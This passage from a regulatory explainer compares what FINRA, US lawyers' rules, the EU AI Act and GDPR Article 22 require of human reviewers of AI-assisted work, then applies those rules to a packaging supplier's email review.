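| FINRA, correspondence | Principal or a suitable delegate | Act on problems found | Set by the firm according to risk | Reviewer, message, date and any action taken |
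| American lawyers' duties | Knowledge of the law and of the tool's limits | Refuse to sign | Before filing | Signature on the filing |
| AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Competence and training | Override or stop the system | While the system is in use | Automatic logs for at least six months |
| AI Act, exception from labelling | Knowledge of the subject | Approve, alter or reject | Before publication, and again after any substantive AI edit | Public contact details for whoever holds editorial responsibility |
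| GDPR Article 22, for a decision not to count as solely automated | Ability to assess the case | Change the decision | Before the decision takes effect | Evidence that the involvement was meaningful |

Every rule in the table requires a reviewer who knows enough to find a problem and has the power to act on it. A junior employee who is only allowed to forward complaints would not be an adequate reviewer under any of them.

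None of these rules sets a minimum catch rate or a maximum number of cases per hour, although the agreements for Utah's prescribing pilots do set numerical targets. A company can therefore appoint a qualified reviewer, keep perfect records and still let through half of the errors. The lawyers' rules come closest to judging the result, because a court can punish whoever signed a filing with false citations, but the test is still whether the signer made a reasonable inquiry.

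Very few of these rules bind the packaging supplier. If it operates in the EU, it must support its staff's AI literacy, and wherever it operates, it can be liable for the content of its emails. A review record like the one for order 4502 would already contain the details FINRA asks firms to record when they review correspondence.
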